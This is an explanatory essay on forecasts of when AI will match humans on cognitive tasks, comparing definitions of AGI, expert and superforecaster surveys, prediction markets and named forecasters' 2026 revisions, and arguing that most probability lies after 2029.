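# When AI will match humans on any cognitive task: the forecasts, and the case for a date well after 2029

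## What "any cognitive task" means, and why 2029 became the reference date

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches human performance across cognitive tasks in general. Cognitive tasks are those people do by thinking, reading, writing, talking or using a computer, without physical labour. Forecasts of AGI's arrival range from 2027 to the second half of this century. In September 2026, the president of OpenAI and the chief executive of Nvidia put its arrival at roughly that time.

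Some of that spread comes from disagreement about machines, but a good deal of it comes from disagreement about what "artificial general intelligence" means, which was loosely defined from the start. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student at the University of Maryland, coined the term in a 1997 paper for a nanotechnology conference, and hardly anyone noticed. *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Shane Legg, later a cofounder of the AI company DeepMind, came up with the same phrase independently in the early 2000s, when he and the researcher Ben Goertzel wanted a name for systems that could handle many kinds of problem. The phrase worked well enough for that, but it is close to useless as the target of a dated prediction until someone specifies which tasks, compared with which people, and at what price. Legg's own recent definition, an agent that can do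 "the kinds of cognitive things that people can typically do", leaves all three open.

### The definitions behind the forecasts

Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. They asked one group about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked another group about full automation of labour, which arrives when the same is true of every occupation. They told both groups to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore jobs like jury service where being human is the qualification.

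An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so the two events ought to fall close together, but the aggregate answers put even odds at 2047 for tasks and 2116 for occupations. Grace and colleagues say they do not know why. Respondents may have pictured physical work only when asked about occupations, or thought about adoption despite the instruction not to. The occupation group had also just considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers one by one, which may have made automating every occupation seem harder. Two descriptions of nearly the same event produced answers 69 years apart, so a ten-year gap between two forecasts may come from how the questions were asked.

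The label HLMI also has a weaker meaning. In their earlier survey, *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom used it for a machine that could match an ordinary person's work in most professions. This is a far lower bar than doing every task, and doing it more cheaply than human workers. Even specialists confuse the two meanings. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues for the research organisation RAND, at one point attaches Müller and Bostrom's definition to the dates that Grace and colleagues collected.

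*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from the Forecasting Research Institute, gives the most carefully specified test. The institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly polls AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters, people whose past forecasts have proved accurate. LEAP defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. The definition uses human performance as of 2025, so the standard does not rise as people get better with AI help.

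Metaculus, an online platform where anyone can make scored forecasts, has two questions that people usually call "weak" and "strong" AGI. Each sets fixed tests that a single unified system must pass. The weak version includes the mathematics section of the SAT (the American college entrance exam) and the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, as The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* explains. The strong version, which Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* reproduces in full, includes assembling a 1:8 scale model Ferrari and holding a two-hour conversation with judges who are trying to expose the machine.

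ARC Prize, a nonprofit that builds puzzle tests for AI, bases its definition on a different idea of intelligence. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, it defines AGI as the ability to "acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". This definition depends on how little experience a system needs to learn something new, which researchers call sample efficiency, and not on what the system already knows.

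| Definition | What a system must do | Performance | Learning | Cost | Adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (Grace and colleagues) | Every task, physical ones included, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Not separately | Yes, below human cost | No |
| Full automation of labour (Grace and colleagues) | Every occupation, better and more cheaply than human workers | Yes | Not separately | Yes, below human cost | No, though some respondents may have assumed it |
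| LEAP's test (Forecasting Research Institute) | Beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of non-physical tasks in every non-physical occupation | Yes | Not separately | Yes, up to 5 times human cost | Barely: it must be on sale |
| "Weak" AGI (Metaculus) | Pass a basic Turing test and a language-puzzle test, reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics, explore all 24 rooms of Montezuma's Revenge | Yes, on four set tests | A little: under 100 hours of play, fewer than ten past exams | No | No |
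| "Strong" AGI (Metaculus) | Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, build the model car, answer expert questions, solve interview-level coding problems | Yes, on four set tests | No | No | No |
| ARC Prize's definition (ARC Prize) | Acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can | Only as the result of learning | Yes | In experience used, rather than money | No |

A hypothetical AI system runs on servers and has no robot body. Its developer has trained it on millions of worked examples from every office profession, and it now outperforms nine out of ten professionals on 95% of the desk work done by accountants, lawyers, programmers and translators. It costs three times a professional's salary to run, and it needs fifty times as much practice as a person on kinds of problems that its training did not cover.

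This system passes LEAP's test. It fails HLMI because it costs more than a human worker and cannot wire a house, and it fails full automation of labour for the same reasons. It could pass the weak Metaculus question if its training happened to cover the right tests, but it fails the strong one because it has no hands. It falls far short of ARC Prize's definition. If its running cost rose from three salaries to six, it would fail LEAP's test even though its abilities had not changed. A machine that learns any new skill from as little practice as a bright adult, but has not yet studied accountancy, would get the opposite result. ARC Prize would have to call it AGI immediately, while LEAP's panelists would not do so until it had completed the equivalent of a few hundred professional educations.

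So these tests cannot be ranked from least to most strict. The strong Metaculus question is too strict for anyone who cares only about cognitive work, because it includes assembling a model car. It is also too lenient, since a system could pass all four of its tests without being able to do a single job from start to finish, and Sarma and colleagues consider the Metaculus criteria less demanding than many common definitions. LEAP's test comes closest to the plain meaning of "any cognitive task", but in it "any" means 90%, and "as well as a person" means as well as a very good professional.

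*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) sets the bar at the "cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult" and adapts the tests psychologists use on people, covering ten domains such as reasoning, memory and perception. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with long-term memory among the worst gaps. A Google DeepMind framework from March 2026, which Kahn describes, also has ten faculties and requires a system to at least match the median adult in all of them. Under either approach, exceptional ability in mathematics cannot make up for a missing memory, though it might under a definition based on economic value.

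None of the six definitions in the table requires anyone to use the system at scale. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments that people conflate: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when it is deployed in ordinary products and workflows; and when it starts to measurably affect productivity, jobs or security. In American factories, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after the early adoption of electricity. Software spreads much faster than wiring, so we can't assume the same lag for AI. But a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour before 2045 can both be right.

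### Learning that changes the model, and learning that does not

The split between performance and learning matters because of how developers build current systems. A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a stretch of text into a prediction of what comes next. In pretraining, developers run the model on an enormous body of text and gradually adjust the parameters to make the text that actually came next more probable. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, and training adjusts the parameters to favour the attempts that score highly. If a program can check the answer, as with a mathematics problem or code that has tests, the scoring can run automatically on a huge scale. This variant is called reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards.

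To turn the trained model into an agent, developers wrap it in a harness, software that gives it memory, tools and a way to act. The harness supplies a goal, and the model writes an action, such as a search or a command. The harness carries out the action and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there, in a loop that can repeat for hours.

By that stage the parameters normally stay fixed, and the agent learns only in context, from the text in front of it. ARC Prize describes an example involving GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. The games in ARC-AGI-3 come with no stated rules or goals. Astra worked out the rules by playing and recorded them in a shorthand it made up as it went, which covered the coordinates of each control, the lengths of moving parts and the order of the next few moves. Within a game, those notes served much as memory does for a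 person. But the parameters didn't change, so if the harness discards the notes, the next attempt starts from nothing. Continual learning, by contrast, would be lasting improvement from experience after training, without the loss of earlier skills.

One of the main disagreements between people who expect AGI by about 2030 (short timelines) and people who expect it well after that (long timelines) is over how far good notes can replace lasting change.

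### Reading a forecast

A forecaster who names a single year is usually summarizing a range of possible dates. The median is the year by which the forecaster thinks AGI has a 50% chance of arriving. The quartiles are the years for 25% and 75%, and half the probability lies between them. For strong AGI, a 2026 snapshot of Metaculus showed a median of November 2030 and quartiles of March 2028 and October 2036. The gap between the median and the later quartile is more than twice the gap between the earlier quartile and the median. Forecasts are typically skewed this way because AGI can arrive only a few years earlier than expected but can arrive decades later.

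The same lopsidedness makes averages misleading. Manifold, a prediction market that copied the strong question word for word, showed an "expected" date in 2036. The gap from 2030 may be partly due to a different crowd, and it is probably also partly arithmetic, since a few forecasts for the 2070s raise the average but barely move the median.

Some forecasts also carry a condition, and it is easy to lose. LEAP's experts first gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that AGI exists. The median answer was 80%. Then they gave a date on the assumption that this happens: a median of 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. To get the plain probability of AGI by some year, multiply the two:

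P(by 2050) = P(before 2100) × P(by 2050, if before 2100) = 0.80 × 0.50 = 0.40

The same calculation gives a 20% chance by 2039 and a 60% chance by 2065. Without the condition, the chance reaches 50% around 2057, several years later than the quoted date of 2050. These figures are rough because they treat the median answers to two questions as if one person had given both. The remaining 20% includes AGI after 2100, AGI never arriving, and AGI that the panel fails to recognise.

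LEAP's forecasts put the chance of AGI by the end of 2029 well under 20%, while forecasts on the strong Metaculus question put it between 25% and 50%. A forecaster with a median in the 2040s can therefore still take 2029 seriously. Arguing for a later date requires showing that most of the probability lies after 2029, not that AGI by then is impossible.

Survey forecasts also depend on how hundreds of opinions are combined. Grace and colleagues collected three points from each respondent, fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) through them, and averaged the curves. The published median is the year when the average curve crosses 50%. The average curve's width reflects both each respondent's uncertainty and the disagreement between respondents, and surveying more researchers will not shrink either. The form of the question also mattered. The median for high-level machine intelligence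 (HLMI) was 17 years away among the half of respondents who were given probabilities and asked for years, but 34 years away among the half who were given years and asked for probabilities. Grace and colleagues weighted the two halves equally because nobody knows which is more accurate.

### How 2029 stuck

The 2029 date comes from the inventor and writer Ray Kurzweil. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), he used the exponential growth of computing power per dollar to argue that machines would reach human-level intelligence by then. His measure was the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation alone. Few AI researchers at the time thought the date worth discussing.

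Legg was an exception. He traces his expectations to reading Kurzweil's book in the early 2000s. For more than a decade he has publicly predicted a date of about 2028, which he restated as a 50% chance in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. In May 2022 Elon Musk wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry's claims, offered him a bet, which gave sceptics as much reason as enthusiasts to pay attention to that year.

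Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Axios in May 2026 that he expected AGI by 2029 or 2030, NDTV reported. That was cautious by his peers' standards. According to NDTV's round-up, Sam Altman of OpenAI said 2028, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic expected systems better than humans at almost everything not long after 2027. By 2024, Musk had moved his forecast for a system smarter than the smartest human to "next year, within two years".

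Over a quarter of a century, Kurzweil, Legg, Musk and Hassabis gave dates within about two years of each other, but this agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because their forecasts were not fully independent. Legg started from Kurzweil's forecast, and Hassabis founded DeepMind with Legg in 2010, with AGI on the front page of the business plan. They also had different things in mind. Fooling a judge in conversation is a much smaller achievement than matching the median adult in all ten of DeepMind's faculties, and Musk gave no definition in his 2022 remark. 2029 is useful as a reference date mainly because it is close and so many people have committed themselves to it.

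### The claims of September 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Greg Brockman, the company's president, told reporters that readers could decide for themselves whether it qualified as AGI, and added, "I think we're there" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). He was vaguer in another remark from the launch, saying that people looking back in a couple of years would date AGI to about this time, and that "it might be about this model" (Live Science, *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*).

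Three days later Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote on X, without hedging, that AGI had arrived. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that OpenAI's official account had avoided the term, and that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published an essay the day Huang posted, calling for extreme caution and a slower pace.

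Marcus objected that Huang had offered neither evidence nor a definition, and called the post "an effort at a takeover of a scientific question by corporate fiat", according to Business Today's *Nvidia's Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (2026). He also raised Nvidia's financial ties to OpenAI. Nvidia had put $30 billion into OpenAI in February, and OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips. Those ties are a reason to discount Huang's word, though they have no bearing on what Astra can do.

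The missing definition is the more serious problem, because Huang's standard has changed. In March he had already declared AGI achieved on Lex Fridman's podcast, where Fridman defined it as an AI that could build a company worth $1 billion. Huang said the company need not stay that valuable, and later in the conversation he put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at zero. According to TechSpot (2026), he called the whole milestone senseless on an earnings call shortly before the September post. OpenAI also has more than one standard. Constantin gives its definition as systems generally smarter than humans, while the company's charter, which Kahn quotes, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". One could at least check the charter's version against real jobs.

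Marcus's own alternative is a ten-point list he drew up with Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, to make the standard of a well-educated adult concrete. By his count, Astra meets one or two of the points. Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, notes that the list includes writing an Oscar-calibre screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could do that, so mastering a new video game within hours, also on the list, is a fairer test. Roytburg also quotes the economist Basil Halperin, who thought the models astounding but still well short of AGI, having spent three hours supervising one while it moved his old playlists to Spotify. That model was GPT-5.6, Astra's predecessor, so the story illustrates the complaint but doesn't settle whether it applies to Astra.

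ARC Prize declined to call Astra AGI even though the model had just scored 99.9% on its newest test in one harness and 62.7% in another. It had said when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The test uses games with fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. The result is strong evidence that Astra meets the "as efficiently as a human can" part of ARC Prize's definition within one family of puzzles, but much weaker evidence that it meets the "any skill" part.

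## What experts, superforecasters and prominent forecasters say

Most published dates for AGI come from asking people. Large panels of researchers and experienced forecasters put it around the middle of the century. A much smaller group who follow AI progress for a living mostly expect it within about five years, and in November 2026 several of them moved their dates to 2027 or close to it.

### Surveys of AI researchers

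Researchers have polled their field about human-level machines for more than fifty years, and Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* collects some of the early results. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a British AI pioneer, asked 67 computer scientists how long machines would take to reach adult human intelligence, and almost none said ten years or less. In 2006 the organisers of a Dartmouth College conference marking the field's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and 50 chose "never".

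Müller and Bostrom's own poll, in 2012 and 2013, produced a much earlier date. It gave an even chance by 2040 of machines that could do most professions as well as a typical person. The result depended heavily on who replied, and a different mix of the same people would have moved it by up to a decade. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 answered. Of those, 72 had recently attended one of two conferences on AGI, and their median was 2040. The field's most cited living researchers gave 2050, though only 29 of 100 replied. Members of the Greek AI association also gave 2050, with about one in ten replying.

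In October 2023, Grace and colleagues reduced that problem by inviting everyone they could reach who had published the year before at any of six leading AI venues. They kept the invitation vague to avoid attracting people with strong views on the subject, and offered $50. They received 2,778 replies from about 18,500 working addresses, a rate of 15%. They looked for signs that people who didn't respond held different views and found no large ones, but such checks can't rule out a difference when 85% of those invited didn't reply.

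The survey repeated questions from 2016 and 2022, so its answers can be compared with earlier ones. The year with an even chance of HLMI was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2060 in 2022 and 2047 in 2023. It moved only one year earlier over six years of rapid progress in deep learning, then thirteen years earlier over the next fourteen months, which included the release of ChatGPT. The date for full automation of labour moved from 2164 in the 2022 survey to 2116 in 2023.

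Over the same fourteen months, researchers' dates for 32 narrower milestones moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of the 32 moved later. The HLMI date moved more partly because its averaged curve rises slowly, from 10% in 2027 to 50% in 2047, or about two percentage points a year. A modest gain in confidence therefore moves the 50% date several years earlier. Still, thirteen years is a large shift when the narrower milestones moved by an average of one, and the general excitement of 2023 seems likely to have contributed.

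Other answers in the survey also suggest that researchers have no settled view. Respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest. When Grace and colleagues asked which occupation machines would take over last, respondents most often named jobs in computing and mathematics. The dates individuals gave varied enormously, yet only 10% of those asked thought they disagreed "a lot" with the typical researcher.

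The researchers' shorter-range forecasts have also tended to give dates that were too late. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that respondents in 2022 did not expect AI to write simple Python code until about 2027. In 2023 they expected AI to need another 22 years to prove theorems fit for the top mathematics journals. But in May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry, as Wiblin (2026) recounts in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*.

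As of early 2026, Sarma and colleagues still treated the 2023 survey as the most recent large one. So the most quoted expert date comes from people who had seen GPT-4 but had not yet seen an AI agent that could do a day's programming work.

A 2025 report on the future of AI research by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scholarly society, found that 76% of respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI. This is an opinion about method, though sceptics often quote it as a forecast. Someone who holds it can still expect a new method to arrive in 2028. The term "current approaches" is also unclear. Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, credits the leap in AI agents at the end of 2025 to more data, more computing power and more reinforcement learning. Respondents would disagree about whether that is scaling or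 something new.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes LEAP, a panel of 339 experts, plus superforecasters and members of the public. LEAP is better than a one-off survey because the same people answer every month and their forecasts are specific enough to score. About half of the variation in the experts' forecasts comes from each expert's own uncertainty and half from disagreement among them, so the typical panelist is not very confident in the panel's view.

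The Forecasting Research Institute asked the panel about AGI in the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Experts and superforecasters both gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. The experts' answers imply roughly a 20% chance by 2039 and a 40% chance by 2050. The superforecasters' median date, assuming AGI arrives before 2100, was 2047, which implies a 40% chance by then.

These figures come from multiplying two group medians. The product matches the median panelist's own estimate if panelists who are more confident that AGI will come also expect it sooner. Suppose three panelists don't fit that pattern. One gives AGI a 99% chance of coming before 2100 and, if it does, a 50% chance of coming by 2050. Another gives 80% and 10%, and the third gives 40% and 90%. The two medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the panelists' own chances of AGI by 2050 are about 50%, 8% and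 36%, so the median is 36% and the average is 31%. We can't tell from the institute's published medians whether its panelists fit the pattern. The experts' unconditional median very probably falls after 2050, but 2057 is more precise than the data allow.

The wording may push the date back further, because the institute asked when more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI exists, which could be some time after AGI arrives. Brockman's and Huang's announcements in September 2026 drew immediate objections, and a panel this mixed could spend a year or two arguing even about a system that met the definition.

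The panel was less conservative on nearer-term questions. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures their time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes at a given success rate. Experts gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete eight-hour software tasks 80% of the time. Superforecasters gave the same chance for 2028, and the public for 2037. For the end of 2026, the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, while the survey was still running, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the increase that the panel expected by December had therefore happened within three weeks of the survey's opening.

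The institute also asked how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, using the statistician Nate Silver's scale for ranking technologies. On average, experts gave a 35% chance to an effect comparable to that of electricity, 24% to that of agriculture and 11% to that of the rise of humans. The last two figures total 35%, well above the 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Perhaps some experts expect AI to rival the invention of agriculture without matching good professionals at desk work, though that would be an odd combination. A simpler explanation is that the figures for social effect are averages, which a few confident people can pull upward, while the AGI figures are medians.

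Panelists had answered the same question nine months earlier. Since then, the experts' expected level on the ten-point scale had risen from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* summarises a survey wave on AI research in which the two groups mostly agreed, and experts expected more progress wherever they differed. By May 2026 the superforecasters had nearly caught up on social effect and were slightly ahead on both AGI and time horizons. Their shift deserves some weight because they were chosen for their accuracy on other subjects and have less of a professional stake in AI. But 74% of the panelists who answered both times stayed within one point of their earlier forecast.

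### Crowd platforms and prediction markets

Each forecaster on Metaculus spreads probability across possible dates and can change their answer at any time. The site takes a median across forecasters, with more weight on recent entries. Its scoring rules give people the best expected score for entering what they believe, but this incentive is weak on a question that may not resolve for ten years.

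In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay $1 if, for example, AGI arrives by a stated date, so a price of 30 cents implies a probability of roughly 30%. Traders who stake more move the price more. These markets work well for an election next month but less well for a distant event. Someone who sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2036 and can buy the contract at 50 cents expects a 20% profit. Over ten years, that is less than 2% a year, and government bonds have lately paid more, so traders have little reason to correct a mistaken price and it can last a long time. Manifold uses play money, so its traders don't give up bond interest, but they also have much less reason to be careful.

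The Metaculus median for strong AGI is November 2030. Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts on the weak and strong AGI questions moved from about fifty years away to about five years from 2025. That is a bigger shift than any survey has shown. Each question resolves when a single system passes a fixed set of tests, so changes in what people mean by AGI cannot explain much of the shift.

### Named forecasters and their revisions

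People who publish forecasts under their own names revise them more often, and by more, than the panels do. In *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), the forecasting company FutureSearch plotted the medians of 13 such people, Metaculus and itself from 2023 to April 2026. It used the same definition for all of them, that AI can do most purely cognitive labour better, faster and more cheaply than humans, but acknowledged that this did not fit some of their forecasts well.

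Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier. During 2025, however, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, moved their dates later, as did Dario Amodei, the forecaster Peter Wildeford and the Metaculus community. Only Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI and careers, moved his date earlier that year. Between January and April 2026, every forecaster on the chart who published a revision moved their date earlier.

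Wiblin recounts that in October 2025 the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents slop and thought that making them work would take a decade. In December, after trying new coding agents, Karpathy wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. Wiblin had spent those months preparing a video on why forecast dates were moving later, but by the time he finished it they had begun to move earlier again. As far as he could tell, nobody had solved any of the problems thought to be holding agents back, such as continual learning, but the agents had become reliable enough to trust with a well-specified job.

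A larger revision followed on 5 November 2026, when METR published an assessment of Anthropic. It estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher", an AI so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it, would probably arrive in 2027. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the forecaster, that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028.

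Three months earlier, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, had published forecasts for a lesser milestone, the automation of coding. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, and he gave a 90% chance that it would happen before April 2030. Lifland's median was January 2030, and he did not reach 90% until October 2070. Halstead reached 90% in 2050. The three are close colleagues who used the same model of AI progress, but their 90% dates spanned four decades.

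The table sets out the most recent statements from nine well-known forecasters, who are often not dating the same thing.

| Forecaster | Target | Earlier view | Latest view | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | Fully automated AI research | August 2026: 50% before 2029 | November 2026: slightly more likely than not in 2027 | Lifland and colleagues; Patel |
| Eli Lifland | Fully automated AI research | Before November 2026: median about 2030 | November 2026: median 2027 | thezvi |
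| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence that could overthrow a government | March 2026: one to four years fits existing trends, for AI in general | November 2026: 1 in 3 within a year if nobody slows down | Wiblin; thezvi |
| Dwarkesh Patel | AI as good as the best experts in every field | Early 2026: probably most of a decade away or more | November 2026: by 2030 | Patel |
| Rob Wiblin | Fully automated AI research | January 2026: plausible by 2029 or 2030 | July 2026: plausible in 2028 | Wiblin |
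| Demis Hassabis | AGI | – | May 2026: 2029 or 2030 | Axios |
| Ege Erdil | Full automation | 2025: AGI about three decades away | November 2026: median 2040 | Patel; Patel |
| Ajeya Cotra | Extreme superintelligence | – | November 2026: some evidence "naively implies" within a year; no median | Mother Jones |
| Ryan Greenblatt | AGI | – | 2026: names evidence that would "radically shorten" his forecast; no date | Wiblin |

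AI researchers give Christiano's forecast unusual weight. He helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, the technique behind ChatGPT, and until this year he headed safety at the US government's main AI agency. In the lectures reproduced as Christiano (2026), *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, he argues that AI will probably improve much faster within a year or two as it automates AI research. His one-in-three figure, which thezvi (2026) discusses in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, implies a two-in-three chance that no such system will exist by late 2027.

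People cite Cotra, who works at METR, and Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety group Redwood Research, as forecasters with short timelines. The table includes their statements partly to warn readers that neither is a median forecast. Cotra was describing what one line of evidence implies if taken at face value. Greenblatt wrote that he would change his forecast radically if Mythos had really made Anthropic's employees four times as productive, as they reported in a company survey. According to Lifland and colleagues, he himself estimated the gain for AI research labour at 1.7 times.

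Erdil has long been one of the most prominent technically minded people with long timelines. In *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*, a recorded discussion at the research group Epoch AI, he argued against his then colleague Matthew Barnett. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil's estimate for AI that transforms economic growth at 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett's at 10 to 15. They disagreed mainly over whether acting as a capable agent is much harder than specialised intelligence. In a 2025 interview with Patel, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu again put AGI about three decades off. Erdil's present median of 2040 is about 15 years earlier than that, if the targets are comparable.

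Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, brought Erdil and Kokotajlo together on 27 November. They agreed on a good deal, though he had expected a debate. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, traced their disagreement to a single mechanism, in which AI takes over AI research and better AI then uses the same chips and data more efficiently to produce still better AI. If this loop runs long enough, a decade of progress could fit into months. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo gives it more than 50%. Kokotajlo also expects present weaknesses, including the need for huge amounts of data, to disappear once progress accelerates.

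Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the main online store for computer games, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed. But he doubts that such progress will speed up further progress enough for AI to match humans on any cognitive task soon.

Because they put the loop on either side of even odds, a moderate disagreement about probability becomes a large disagreement about dates. Let *q* be the chance that the loop produces AGI by the end of 2029, and let *F(t)* be the chance of AGI by a later year *t* if it does not. The overall chance is

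P(AGI by *t*) = *q* + (1 − *q*) × *F(t)*

If *q* is 55%, the median falls before 2030 regardless of *F*. If *q* is 15%, the overall chance reaches 50% only when *F(t)* reaches 41%, so the median is close to that of the slower path. If the slower path's median is in the mid-2040s, the two forecasters publish dates well over a decade apart, even though they differ by only 40 percentage points on one question.

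### Why the panels are decades later than the specialists

Some of the gap comes from what the two groups are forecasting. The AI Futures Project's dates assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and its August figures assumed the fastest pace technically possible. LEAP's panelists had to allow for regulation, war, chip shortages and anything else that might delay AI. LEAP also requires that a product be on sale at a limited price and that a majority of the panel call it AGI. These differences might explain a few years of the gap, or more if governments intervene, but they are unlikely to explain two decades.

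The panel answered in spring, before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and six months before METR's report on Anthropic. Its median therefore differs from Kokotajlo's November forecast in timing as well as in who was asked. A wave of LEAP run today would probably give earlier dates. But the experts' view of AI's importance had moved by only a fifth of a point in nine months that included the arrival of useful coding agents, which suggests that no single report would bring their forecasts near 2027.

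The rest of the gap seems to come from real differences in judgement, which more information may not resolve. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. The worried participants, all specialists in the subject, put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. Although that question was about danger rather than dates, the answers reflect a familiar divide between specialists, who reason from how the technology works, and generalists, who start from how rarely predictions of upheaval come true.

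Generalists can miss a change that has no precedent, and most of LEAP's experts do not measure frontier models full-time. Specialists chose the subject themselves, and someone who thinks AGI is forty years away has little reason to join a forecasting group devoted to its imminent arrival or to publish a new median every quarter. A list of prominent forecasters will therefore contain too many people with short timelines. FutureSearch's chart may have the same bias, because it covers only people who had published two or more precise forecasts, and its author decided whose definitions were close enough to include.

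They also share information and learn from each other. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) describes the community as small and reports that Cotra and Christiano are married. Kokotajlo's August forecast rested partly on deference to Lifland and Greenblatt about how quickly AI was speeding up programmers. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel thanks Thomas Larsen, who worked on the AI Futures Project's best-known scenario, for helping him research and write it. Both Patel and the AI Futures Project relied on METR's report. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic working on it, and Anthropic then redacted the most important evidence as proprietary. If that evidence is weaker than METR judged, all these revisions are wrong for the same reason.

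The loss can be put in numbers. When *n* forecasters have equally reliable judgement and their errors share an average correlation of *ρ*, the group is worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) × *ρ*)

independent forecasters. Ten people whose errors correlate at 0.8 are worth about 1.2. Nobody has measured the correlation among AI forecasters, and 0.8 is only an illustration. Size does not rescue the panels either. At a correlation of just 0.3, LEAP's 339 experts would be worth a little over three independent ones, because they read the same news and could share the same blind spot. Sarma and colleagues take some encouragement from the fact that surveys, crowds and models have all moved towards earlier dates. But the people behind all three were watching the same products appear, and many had read each other's forecasts.

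The pattern of revisions is also evidence of forecast quality. FutureSearch points out that good forecasters should not be able to predict the direction of their next revision, since their current forecast should already include anything predictable. When almost everyone moves later for a year and then earlier for a year, they may be following the general mood. The news may also have changed direction twice, and forecasters who share the same news will move together even if each of them reasons perfectly.

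In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz leans towards the first explanation. He thinks that many of the November revisions corrected a failure to take earlier evidence seriously, and that some people then overshot by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome. He puts the chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under". His estimate is close to Christiano's and well above Erdil's, and all three give later years a large share of the probability.

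The medians are probably the least useful part of these forecasts for settling on a date. A forecaster who predicts AGI in 2040 but allows a 10% to 20% chance of runaway progress within three years has more in common with one who predicts 2027 than either has with a survey respondent who answered 2116. The forecasts give fairly good grounds for taking AGI before 2030 seriously, but fairly weak grounds for choosing between the mid-2030s and the 2050s. The sharpest disagreement is over whether AI research can speed itself up, so measurements of that process are more useful than another round of polling.

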